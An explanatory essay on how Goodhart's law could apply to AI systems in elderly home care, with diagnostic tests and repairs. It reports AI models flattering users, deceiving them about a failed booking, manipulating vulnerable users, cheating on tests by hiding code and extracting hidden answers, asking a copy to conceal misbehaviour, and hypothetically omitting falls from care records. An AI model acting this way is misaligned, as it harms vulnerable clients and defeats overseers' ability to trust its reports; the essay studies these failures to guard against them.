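An AI system that phoned clients every evening could ask each of them about falls, which hardly anyone had asked the dialysis patients about unprompted. AI systems can also keep lonely people company, remind people to take tablets, detect falls with a camera or floor sensor, plan workers' rounds and write up visits. All of these jobs produce numbers that whoever pays for the system can use to judge it.

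The four kinds of failure are the same as for human carers, but a score can affect an AI system much more directly. A care worker who hears about a satisfaction target still has her habits, her conscience and her liking for the client to guide her. A developer can train an AI system on the target, repeatedly adjusting the system to do more of whatever scored well. A provider that can't train a system can still try several versions and keep the one with the best scores.

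The pairings in this table are illustrations, not a survey of what payers use.

| Job | Possible score | How the score could rise without better care |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Ratings after each chat | Agree with whatever the client says |
| Evening check-in call | Share of clients who report no problems | Ask "All well?" and hang up |
| Tablet reminders | Bottle openings soon after a reminder | Remind people who were about to take the tablet anyway |
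| Fall detection | Share of alarms that prove to be real | Ignore all but the most obvious falls |
| Planning rounds | Share of visits that reach their booked minutes | Book shorter visits |
| Writing records | Share of records with every box filled | Fill the boxes by guesswork |

A system that learns from accurate data can still come to favour tablet reminders that have no effect. In an invented example, a woman takes her tablet at 8 a.m. on 80% of days without any help. A system can remind her at 7.55 a.m. or at 6 p.m., and a sensor logs whether she opens the bottle within the hour. She opens it after 80% of morning reminders, even if she never looks at them. If the system instead sends an evening reminder only on days she has missed, she opens the bottle after just 30% of reminders, but the share of days on which she takes the tablet rises from 80% to 86%. A system that learns from the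 success rate per reminder will choose 7.55 a.m., which doesn't change how often she takes the tablet.

This is a causal failure, because the openings followed the reminder but didn't result from it. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model that learns without accounting for the causes behind its data can end up optimising a metric at odds with the goal. One of the three causal structures they distinguish is the confounder, a hidden common cause. Here the confounder is the woman's morning habit, which produces both the good score and the benefit. In the HeartStrong trial, reminders and prizes hardly changed adherence, which is a reason to expect that many reminders add as little as this one.

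### How hard the system searches

An agency that wants better ratings for its evening calls might try two or three scripts, while an AI system could generate and test thousands. This difference in optimisation strength, or how far someone goes in searching for a high score, can make a useful metric harmful even if the metric doesn't change.

Suppose a developer can choose from a huge number of possible call scripts. For 99% of them, the client's rating equals the true benefit of the call, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. The other 1% flatter the client and skip the awkward questions about falls and tablets. Those calls have a benefit of 2 points but get a rating of 12. The developer tests a random sample of scripts and keeps the one with the highest rating.

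| Scripts tested | Average rating of the winner | Average benefit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Across all the scripts, rating and benefit have a correlation of about 0.94, so the metric would have looked reliable to anyone who checked it before using it. A developer who tests ten scripts gets most of the available benefit and has less than a one in ten chance of including a flattering script, but one who tests a thousand will almost certainly end up with a flattering script. The failure is extremal because ratings are perfectly accurate up to 10 and worthless above that.

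*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that language models can follow a curve of the same shape. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This prediction is a metric, and checking it at every stage would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people. They called its score the "gold" score, trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

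They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, high scores gradually change the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far either method had moved the answers away from the original model's, as a distance d (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gold score R then followed

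best of n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under the second, it is back at the start at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With best-of-n sampling, d grows slowly as the number of answers increases. It is about 1.2 for ten answers, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

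Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did little better than guessing. A home-care agency that gets 300 completed questionnaires a year would therefore probably have too little data to train a good reward model on its own clients, though a questionnaire isn't equivalent to a paired comparison.

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect to explain the curve. If the only problem had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so they attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The "gold" score was itself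 only another model's output, so the experiment doesn't show where the peak would come if real people judged the answers.

### When a high score becomes harmful

Over-optimisation can waste effort or do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that which of these happens depends on how common very large errors are. Their model is the one behind the regressional effect,

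M = G + ξ

where ξ is the gap between metric and goal, and is independent of the goal. The important part of ξ is its tail, the range of rare, extreme values. If the gap follows a normal distribution, values ten standard deviations out practically never occur. If it follows a power law, the probability falls much more slowly, and enormous errors turn up now and then.

When the goal and the gap between metric and goal are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, though metric and goal become less correlated among the top scorers. When the goal has a maximum and the gap has a somewhat heavier, exponential tail, the goal improves and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, since further optimisation neither helps nor harms. If the gap instead has a power-law tail, the result is strong Goodhart, in which the goal improves at first and then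 falls, eventually to the average that a random choice would have given. This happens because the quality of a service is limited while the error in its score is not, so the highest scores mostly reflect very large errors.

For heavy-tailed gaps between metric and goal, they offer a rough guide to how selective a payer can safely be. If the correlation between metric and goal is ρ, the payer shouldn't select a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 allows the top 48%, and 0.99 allows the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no care metric approaches. The guide is cautious for the evening-call scripts, where the limit would be the top 36%. A random pick from the top 5% would still have an average benefit of 8.2 points, although the top 1% consists entirely of flattering scripts.

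A satisfaction scale that ends at ten limits how large an error can get. A reward model's score usually has no maximum, so a developer who replaces the questionnaire with a model trained on its answers may remove that limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that changes the person it serves. An algorithm recommends content, represented by a single number, and the user says whether they would like a higher or lower one. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already consumed. The developer's test underestimates this drift because it gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past items, when the true figure is 5. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, when the best available true score was 56,539. The researchers don't consider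 such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows an effect to look for in AI companions, because months of agreeable conversation could change what a client enjoys.

The independence assumption may not hold in care. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops it. With a normal goal and a normal gap, dependence makes little difference. As long as the goal varies more than the gap, the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the metric vanishes, which the paper calls benign. The result is much worse in its heavy-tailed example, where large gaps tend to occur when the goal is low. Selection then drives the goal towards its minimum of zero, in proportion to

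1 / m^(b − 1)

where m is the score needed for selection and b is larger for lighter tails. If b is 3, doubling m cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and if b is 4, to an eighth. The lighter tail does more harm here because a very large error then occurs only when the goal is very low.

Satisfaction scores could fail in a similar way. A man who has no visitors may give his AI companion top marks because he has nobody else to talk to. If the companion has also made him less willing to see other people, the highest ratings will come from some of the people who are doing worst.

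### Training on approval

Meta has trained a chatbot on a signal similar to a satisfaction score. Users of its assistant can give a message a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users to compare them.

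| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts received | Effect on the helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small fall |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall |

The safety score fell by a similar amount in both optimised versions. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and over-optimised versions repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so a fond goodbye had been a sign that the chat went well. Training led the chatbot to produce these goodbyes even when the chat had not gone well, which is a causal Goodhart failure.

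Han and colleagues also found that the heart model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, since people seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to offset the problem. In care, a system could get a lower heart score for refusing to tell a client how to double her sleeping tablets.

New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in their second week, so hearts did carry some information. But continued use is the company's goal at least as much as the user's. If a companion helps a widow join a lunch club and she stops chatting with it, a payer should count that as a success.

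In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't specify how much of the problem came from the ratings.

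Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check, because the model had just learned to be liked. A care provider would have the same problem if it trained a companion on clients' ratings and then tested it with a satisfaction survey.

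Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on approval from simulated users in an early experiment (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one test, users with problems such as addiction asked a chatbot for support, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged their habit and gave everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity detected almost none of this behaviour.

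In another test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. After training, the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of the trip.

The experiments used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results show what approval training can produce, but not how often it does so in products. But the same conditions exist in care. A few clients in any large group will be confused or very dependent, and many of them can't check whether the system really telephoned the surgery.

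### What flattery does to people

Flattery is common in general-purpose chatbots, and people like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models accounts of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than humans did. When an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

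Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who got flattery felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment with written replies, whether people thought the reply came from a human or a machine made no clear difference to their judgements about the quarrel, so an "AI" label may not protect anyone.

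Those were effects of a single exchange on what people said they would do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of a three-week study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the flattering AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A payer who compared AI companions by satisfaction scores would also choose the flattering one.

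Brief daily use of an AI companion may be enough to shift people's preferences. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a 28-day study, carried out with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. These figures measure stated preferences, so they don't show how much human contact people gave up.

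Real conversations show a similar conflict between approval and benefit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with more potential to disempower users got higher approval ratings. This correlation doesn't show that the disempowering parts caused the higher ratings. Severe cases were a small percentage, though the paper estimates that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations take place every day.

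The participants in Cheng's experiments had an average age of 38, and flattery may affect an isolated woman of 84 differently. She may have fewer friendships to lose, but also less chance of replacing one. An AI companion could also help her more than it helps a student with a busy social life, because she would often otherwise be alone. This is a strong reason not to train AI companions for lonely people on clients' ratings alone, though it doesn't rule out using them.

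### A tool or an agent?

An AI system that only follows a flawed score has no separate goals, so it is better understood as the principal's tool than as an adversary. Training made Meta's chatbot more likely to end a response with lines like "Sending Love!", and this didn't require the chatbot to know anything about the scoring. Failures like this are extremal or causal, and whoever chose the score is responsible for them.

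The tool description fits less well when a system acts on the scoring process itself. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models weren't capable enough to do this. A June evaluation by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, shows that more recent models are. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a series of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods, which METR counts as cheating. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

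| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating, and METR could choose how to count it only because it had looked for it. A payer who sees only a care system's monthly scores is in effect using the last row.

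The evidence carries over to care only in part. A software task usually has an automatic test that a program can find and examine, whereas a client's opinion of her breakfast isn't stored in a file. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a reminder system with a narrow job might never do it. But a care system with access to its own logs, to the survey schedule and to the fields in the visit record would have something to exploit. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

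METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It would be more worried if later models seemed to cheat much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Care payers face the same difficulty, because a system that produces no suspicious records may still be cheating in ways that are harder to detect.

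It isn't clear that a cheating model's goals differ from its developer's in the sense the theory requires. Unlike the agent in a cobra effect, a system trained only on the score may have no earlier goal to protect. Its behaviour can still break the link between the metric and what the principal wanted, using methods the principal would reject. For practical purposes, it seems reasonable to call the failure adversarial when the system changes its behaviour in response to how people check the score, whatever is happening inside it.

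There may also be a human adversary behind the system. Suppose a provider tries two record-writing programs, notices that one reports half as many falls, and buys it without asking why. The provider is then using the program to game the payer, however simple the program is. If the payer had instead chosen that program for every provider because its records looked tidy, the failure would be causal.

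### An AI caregiver that writes the visit record

An AI system could improve care records considerably. It can apply one definition of a fall in every home and at every hour, and ask each client the same question in the same words. A visit log shows that a worker stayed 29 minutes, but a system that listened to the visit could also note that the client refused a wash and ate half her breakfast. If two homes use the same system, their fall counts become easier to compare than counts that depend on how conscientious the night staff are. (An update halfway through the year could spoil the comparison, just as new cameras would.)

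Problems start when a payer also uses the record to score the system that writes it. In a hypothetical case, the 84-year-old woman with heart failure and a bad hip has an AI caregiver. It talks to her through a speaker, watches for falls with a camera, reminds her about her tablets and exercises, and writes the daily record. Its monthly score is her satisfaction rating out of ten, minus a penalty for each recorded fall. She falls about one and a half times a year, or 0.125 times a month.

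The developer lets the system learn from its scores, and over time it could drift towards any of three changes. It could persuade her to do balance exercises that halve her falls but bore her, so her rating drops by 0.3 points. It could encourage her to stay in her chair, which cuts her falls by 80% while she stays there. Or it could leave her falls out of the record. In this example, the last two don't affect her rating.

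| What the system does | Change in score if a fall costs 2 points | Change in score if a fall costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gets her to exercise | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Keeps her in her chair | +0.20 | +1.00 |
| Leaves falls out of the record | +0.25 | +1.25 |

With the small penalty, exercise lowers the score. If a payer notices this and raises the penalty to ten points, exercise becomes worthwhile, but leaving falls out of the record still scores highest. No penalty on recorded falls can change that, because prevention can at most bring the recorded count to zero, and omitting falls does the same without any effort from her.

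The system can reduce the fall count without recording anything false. Its camera footage will often leave it unclear whether she fell or sat down heavily, so the software records a fall only when its estimated probability is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off starts at 60% and the developer lets it adjust along with the system's other settings. Higher cut-offs produce fewer recorded falls and better scores, so it may rise to 95%. Every entry in the record is then true, but most of her falls are missing. This is closer to a causal failure than an adversarial one, because the developer allowed the cut-off to be adjusted to improve the score. It would look more adversarial if the system left out falls except in weeks when an inspector was comparing the record with the video.

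Nursing homes also leave falls out of their records, but staff make different mistakes in different homes, and some nurses record everything. If one AI system with a 95% cut-off looks after people in a thousand homes, it leaves out the same kinds of fall in all of them, so no home stands out. Hospital claims would still reveal a broken hip, but the system's log may be the only record of the earlier, minor falls that could have served as a warning.

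The woman may also ask for the omission herself. If she slips in the bathroom, gets up unhurt and says, "Don't put that down, they'll move me into a home," agreeing would improve both parts of the score. A human carer might agree out of kindness or to avoid filling in a form, but she can weigh the request against what she knows of the woman's hip and the daughter's worries. An AI system could be designed to weigh the request in the same way, but training it on this score would push it towards agreeing every time.

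## How can one tell which failure is at work, and what repairs it?

When an AI caregiver's log shows a client falling less often, the payer needs information from outside the log to tell whether she is steadier, walks less, has falls that go unrecorded or has had a lucky year. Each explanation calls for a different response. Luck is the easiest explanation to check.

### Noise: measure the same thing twice

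The payer can measure the same providers again before their quality has had time to change. If that isn't practical, it can split each provider's survey answers at random into two halves, score each half, and work out the correlation r between the halves across all providers. The full score rests on twice as many answers as each half, so its reliability is higher than r:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

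If r is 0.2, reliability is 0.33 and two-thirds of the variation between providers is luck. If r is 0.8, reliability is 0.89 and only about a tenth is luck. High reliability rules out luck as the main cause of the variation, but it doesn't rule out inaccurate records, since a home that habitually leaves out falls does so in both halves.

Two years of scores allow another check, because noise makes high and low scorers move back towards the average by the same proportion. With a reliability of 0.5, agencies that scored 10 points above average will be about 5 above the next year, and those 10 below will be about 5 below. Suppose the payer gave the top group a prize and sent inspectors to the bottom group. If both groups move by 5 points, neither policy seems to have had an effect. If the inspected agencies rise to 1 point below average, the inspections probably improved either the care or the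 paperwork.

### Extremal: look for a bend

For this test the payer needs a separate measure of the goal, such as how far clients can walk, for clients with low, middling and high scores. The payer groups clients by score, plots each group's average outcome, draws a straight line through the middle groups and checks whether the outer groups lie off that line. If they don't, there is no sign of an extremal failure in the range observed. If outcomes level off as minutes increase, extra minutes at that level achieve little, and if outcomes get worse, the extra minutes may be doing harm.

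A downward bend can also appear when care helps everybody, because frailer people tend to get more of it, as in Australia's homes. The payer can reduce this problem by following the same clients when their hours change for a reason unrelated to health, such as a new budget rule.

The plot can't show what will happen at scores that nobody has reached yet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, calls extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. It is therefore safer to raise a target in small steps and redraw the plot after each one.

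### Causal: change the metric and watch the goal

Suppose clients whose visits are ten minutes longer score 6 points higher on a quality-of-life scale. To find out whether the extra time causes the higher scores, the payer funds ten more minutes per visit at a randomly chosen half of its agencies. It confirms from the logs that visits got longer. Six months later, it compares the quality-of-life scores of all clients in the two groups of agencies, including those who refused the extra time.

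A difference close to 6 points would mean the minutes cause most of the benefit. A difference close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would mean long visits had been a sign of something else, such as good management. If visits hardly got longer, the payer has tested its way of lengthening them but learned little about the effect of the minutes. The HeartStrong trial of reminders and prizes for heart patients had this weakness.

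Data from selection alone can't replace such an experiment. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures in their tests of language models to behave like regressional ones, since in both cases the metric rises by more than the goal. Their example is again answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long.

Trials are expensive when the harm is rare. About 3.4% of long-stay nursing-home residents have a recorded serious fall in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one-fifth, a trial would need about 10,000 residents in each group, and more if it assigned whole homes. Studying a policy change is a cheaper substitute if some similar places are exempt from it. Medicare's switch in therapy payments provided such a substitute for studying therapy minutes. But the effects of anything else that changed on the same date can be mistaken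 for effects of the policy.

### Adversarial: look for a pile at the cut-off

If a reward depends on a threshold, the payer can check whether scores pile up just above it. The economist Justin McCrary devised a standard test. An analyst counts the providers in narrow score bands, fits a smooth line to the counts on each side of the threshold, and tests whether the two lines meet there.

*Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* (Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues, 2021) applied it to flu vaccination of frontline staff in English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. From 2016, a typical trust stood to lose between £1 million and £2 million if too few staff had the vaccine.

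| Season | Target | Trusts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 70%, recommended without a national payment | 14% |
| 2016/17 | 75% | 43% |
| 2017/18 | 70% | 74% |
| 2018/19 | 75% | 60% |
| 2019/20 | 80% | 56% |

In all four paid seasons, trusts were roughly 7 to 11 times as densely packed just above the target as just below it. There was no such jump in the four seasons before the payment. Late in the season, trusts tended to vaccinate either almost nobody or just enough people to reach the target.

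If an agency books half-hour visits and its workers keep to the rota, an honest log will also show many visits of 30 minutes and few of 27, whether or not anyone pays for 30. The vaccination figures suggest how to tell whether a target caused such a cluster. That cluster moved with the target down to 70% and up again, and there had been none at 70% when that figure was only advice. A payer could likewise compare the agency's visits with those of clients whose funding has no half-hour minimum.

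A cluster of results that follows the target shows only that providers are responding to it. As Liaqat and colleagues point out, a trust can land just above 75% because it worked hard and then stopped, or because it adjusted the figures. The rules left room for adjustment, since a trust could count nurses in training among the vaccinated but leave them out of the staff total. But median uptake ranged from 46% to 58% before the payment and from 71% to 80% afterwards, and bookkeeping seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

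Ambulance times are harder to explain by effort. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Accurately recorded response times should thin out gradually on both sides of eight minutes, because crews can't control traffic to the second. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites inspectors who found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to under eight minutes. One pattern showed a spike at eight minutes and hardly any times just beyond it.

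### Adversarial: compare records and remove the reward

A record that the provider doesn't control can help separate effort from manipulation, as hospital claims did for falls. English hospitals had a four-hour target for time spent in the emergency department. According to Bevan and Hood, hospitals reported in 2004/05 that they had met it for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had stayed four hours or less.

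Patients may misremember their waits or start the clock at a different moment, so a gap like this doesn't prove anyone cheated. A gap that opens only after the reward begins is better evidence of cheating. The share of patients who reported waits under four hours had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests waits did get shorter, though perhaps by less than the hospitals claimed.

Removing the reward gives more information. If the score falls and the people receiving care do no worse, the extra score was padding, whether wasted effort or false entries. If the score falls and they do worse, the reward had been producing useful care. If nothing changes, either the good practice has become a habit or the reward never had much effect. The test can hurt people. Liaqat and colleagues cite evidence that performance can fall sharply after an incentive ends. It is safer to remove the reward in a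 few randomly chosen places and track an independent measure of the goal.

These tests can also stop working once providers know about them. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Bevan and Hood note that statistical monitoring of death rates, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But they think he would probably have stayed below the alarm threshold if he had known it. Similarly, an agency that expects a bunching test can report 78% instead of 75%.

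### Repairs for noise and extremes

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and says to "just use Bayes!" This means replacing each score with the estimate from the reliability formula, which shrinks the score towards the average. The payer then stops rewarding luck, but even excellent small providers find it harder to stand out.

Shrinkage can also hide bad care. Suppose the small agency from the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.31, scores 13 points below average. Its shrunken score is 4 points below average, so inspectors who visit only agencies more than 5 points below would not visit it. Yet the chance that its true quality is more than 5 points below average is nearly 40%. Inspectors should use that probability instead of the shrunken score. Pooling three years of answers would raise reliability to 0.57, but inspectors would take longer to notice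 a decline.

For extremal failures, Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests using a metric to set a standard rather than trying to maximise it. A payer could set an acceptable range for visit minutes or blood pressure and pay nothing extra for results beyond it.

British family doctors worked under limits of this kind. Their 2004 contract gave a practice the maximum payment on a clinical measure once it had treated between 50% and 90% of eligible patients, depending on the measure. Doctors could also exempt patients for reasons such as terminal illness, extreme frailty or an informed refusal. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *Mind the gap!*, analysed 8,407 English practices in 2005–06. On average, practices earned a share of the maximum payment that was 13.3 percentage points higher than the share of patients they treated. Just over half of this gap came from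 the limits and the rest from exemptions. The gap was 48 points for beta-blockers in heart disease, where full payment required treating only 50% of eligible patients.

Fleetcroft and colleagues would raise every limit to 100% and keep the exemptions. This makes sense for a treatment that benefits nearly everyone who isn't exempt, but less sense for care minutes, where the benefit levels off, or for blood pressure in frail people. Their figures don't show how many patients missed treatment because of the limits, since many practices kept treating people after the payments stopped.

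An upper limit creates another cut-off, and providers may bunch there. Bunching can persist even with a sliding scale, although the scale should help. In 2019/20, hospitals earned partial payment on a scale from 60% to 80% vaccination and still bunched just above 80%.

### Repairs for wrong causes and gaming

If improving a metric turns out not to advance the goal, the payer can reward an action that does. Liaqat and colleagues cite a trial in which hospital staff were given a flu-jab appointment in advance, and vaccination rose from 16% to 28%. In home care, the payer might fund a pharmacist's review of medicines instead of rewarding a higher refill rate. But the action then becomes a metric, and an agency can deliver a hasty review that still counts. Manheim warns that prescribing exact methods can also discourage better ones. A school that rewards teachers for hours in the classroom may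 discourage them from preparing lessons.

Independent data and random checks are the obvious repairs for gaming. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in English health care, where the institutions being rated supplied much of the data and nobody checked it systematically. When the Audit Commission, then a public auditor, made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

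A payer needn't audit every provider if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false record earns an agency £1,000, and auditors check one record in 20 and always recover the £1,000 when they catch a false one. The agency loses money on average only if it is also fined more than £19,000. A fine that large would be cruel if a tired worker had made an honest mistake, so the payer may have to check more records and fine less.

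The checks should be unpredictable. If the payer compared video with the log on random days, an AI caregiver would gain nothing by learning to record falls accurately only in inspection weeks. Bevan and Hood also recommend face-to-face scrutiny. They cite research on nursing-home inspections in the US and Australia that found a staff member nearly always gave inspectors a useful tip. A visit takes longer than a data check, but staff can describe things that no one thought to record.

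Manheim considers keeping the metric secret, or choosing it after the work is done. People tend to work out a secret metric once they see who gets the rewards, and choosing the metric afterwards lets a payer favour its friends. Randomly varying the weight on each metric makes gaming less profitable, but providers may find that unfair too.

Paired metrics can address some extremal and adversarial failures. A payer that counts only falls gives mobility no weight, and Manheim argues that even a rough measure of a neglected goal can reduce that bias. If the payer also counts the time the 84-year-old woman spends on her feet, her caregiver can no longer make her care look better by keeping her in her chair. The pair fails if the same caregiver can falsify both numbers. A physiotherapist who tests her walking twice a year would be a better source for the mobility measure.

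### Why the wrong repair fails

| Repair | Noise | Beyond the useful range | Wrong cause | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data, or shrinkage | Helps | No help | No help | No help |
| Upper limit | Little help | Helps | Limits the waste | Lowers the stakes but adds a cut-off |
| Trial before paying | No help | Helps if it covers high scores | Helps | Little help |
| Random audit | No help | No help | No help | Helps |
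| Paired metric | Can add noise | Helps | Can reveal the problem | Helps if someone else records it |

An auditor may find every entry correct at a 60-bed home with no serious falls. The home can still have four serious falls next year by chance, and its records will still be correct. An audit also would not find an error in the records of a client who received 300 minutes of care and benefited from only 200.

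Larger samples have the opposite weakness. If an agency's score has a fixed bias B, and a single answer has variance v, the average squared error with n answers is

B² + v/n

The agency that left unhappy clients off its survey list added 4 points to its satisfaction score. The typical error (the square root of this average) is about 7 points with 40 answers, 4.5 with 300, and just over 4 with 3,000. More answers can't bring it below 4, and they make the wrong score look more trustworthy. Correcting the list would remove the bias, but with 40 answers chance would still move the score by 5 or 6 points.

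### Are these the right four kinds?

Critics have questioned whether all four kinds belong together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't what Goodhart meant, because the relationship between the measure and the goal doesn't collapse. If tall people are better at basketball on average, height is an imperfect guide to ability, but using it to select players doesn't make it a worse one.

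This is largely right as history, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match the original discussions. The correlation between score and quality does weaken among top scorers. In the small-agency example, it is about 0.55 across all agencies but only 0.26 among the top tenth by score. An extra point still predicts the same gain in quality, though, so the metric hasn't become misleading in a new way. The practical reason to keep the category is that disappointed payers often blame complacency or cheating for what was only luck, and then choose the wrong repair.

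The post also calls "adversarial" too broad and suggests separating badly shaped incentives, such as a tax that jumps at a certain income, from corrupted information. The distinction is useful in care because a payer can smooth a payment that jumps at 720 minutes of therapy, but unrecorded falls need an independent record. In a reply, Manheim agrees that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He adds that failures among several parties are the same ones a single party can suffer, but caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

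On that view, "adversarial" describes who broke the link, while the other three terms describe how it broke. A manager who keeps residents in their chairs to lower the fall count causes an extremal failure for adversarial reasons, so the categories overlap. The post's author notes that it is hard to show the categories are exclusive or complete when they are defined in such different terms, but has come to accept this as probably the best anyone can do.

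Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds of failure often occur together, so a diagnosis may have to estimate how much each contributed. Suppose an agency's recorded falls drop from 100 to 50 a year after a payer offers it a bonus for reducing them. Hospital records suggest that actual falls among its clients dropped by 20%, while falls among similar clients of agencies without a bonus dropped by 10%. If the hospital figures represent all falls, about 10 of the 50 fewer recorded falls would have been avoided anyway, and another 10 may have been avoided because of the bonus. The other 30 happened but were not recorded. The payer would still have to check whether some of the actual drop came from clients walking less.

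Manheim's later paper adds a failure that seems to fall outside the four types, in which the goal itself is unclear or contradictory. If a daughter wants her mother safe and the mother wants to climb the stairs, no metric can satisfy both, and they need to talk before anyone chooses what to measure.

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, presents a rival scheme developed at Convergence Analysis, a research group. It classifies failures by what the decision-maker got wrong:

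- Structure: which things affect which. A payer thinks refills make people healthy, when careful habits lead to both.
- Function: the shape of an effect. Minutes help, but each one helps less than the last.
- Randomness: how chance behaves. A payer plans for ordinary accidents and meets a far worse one.

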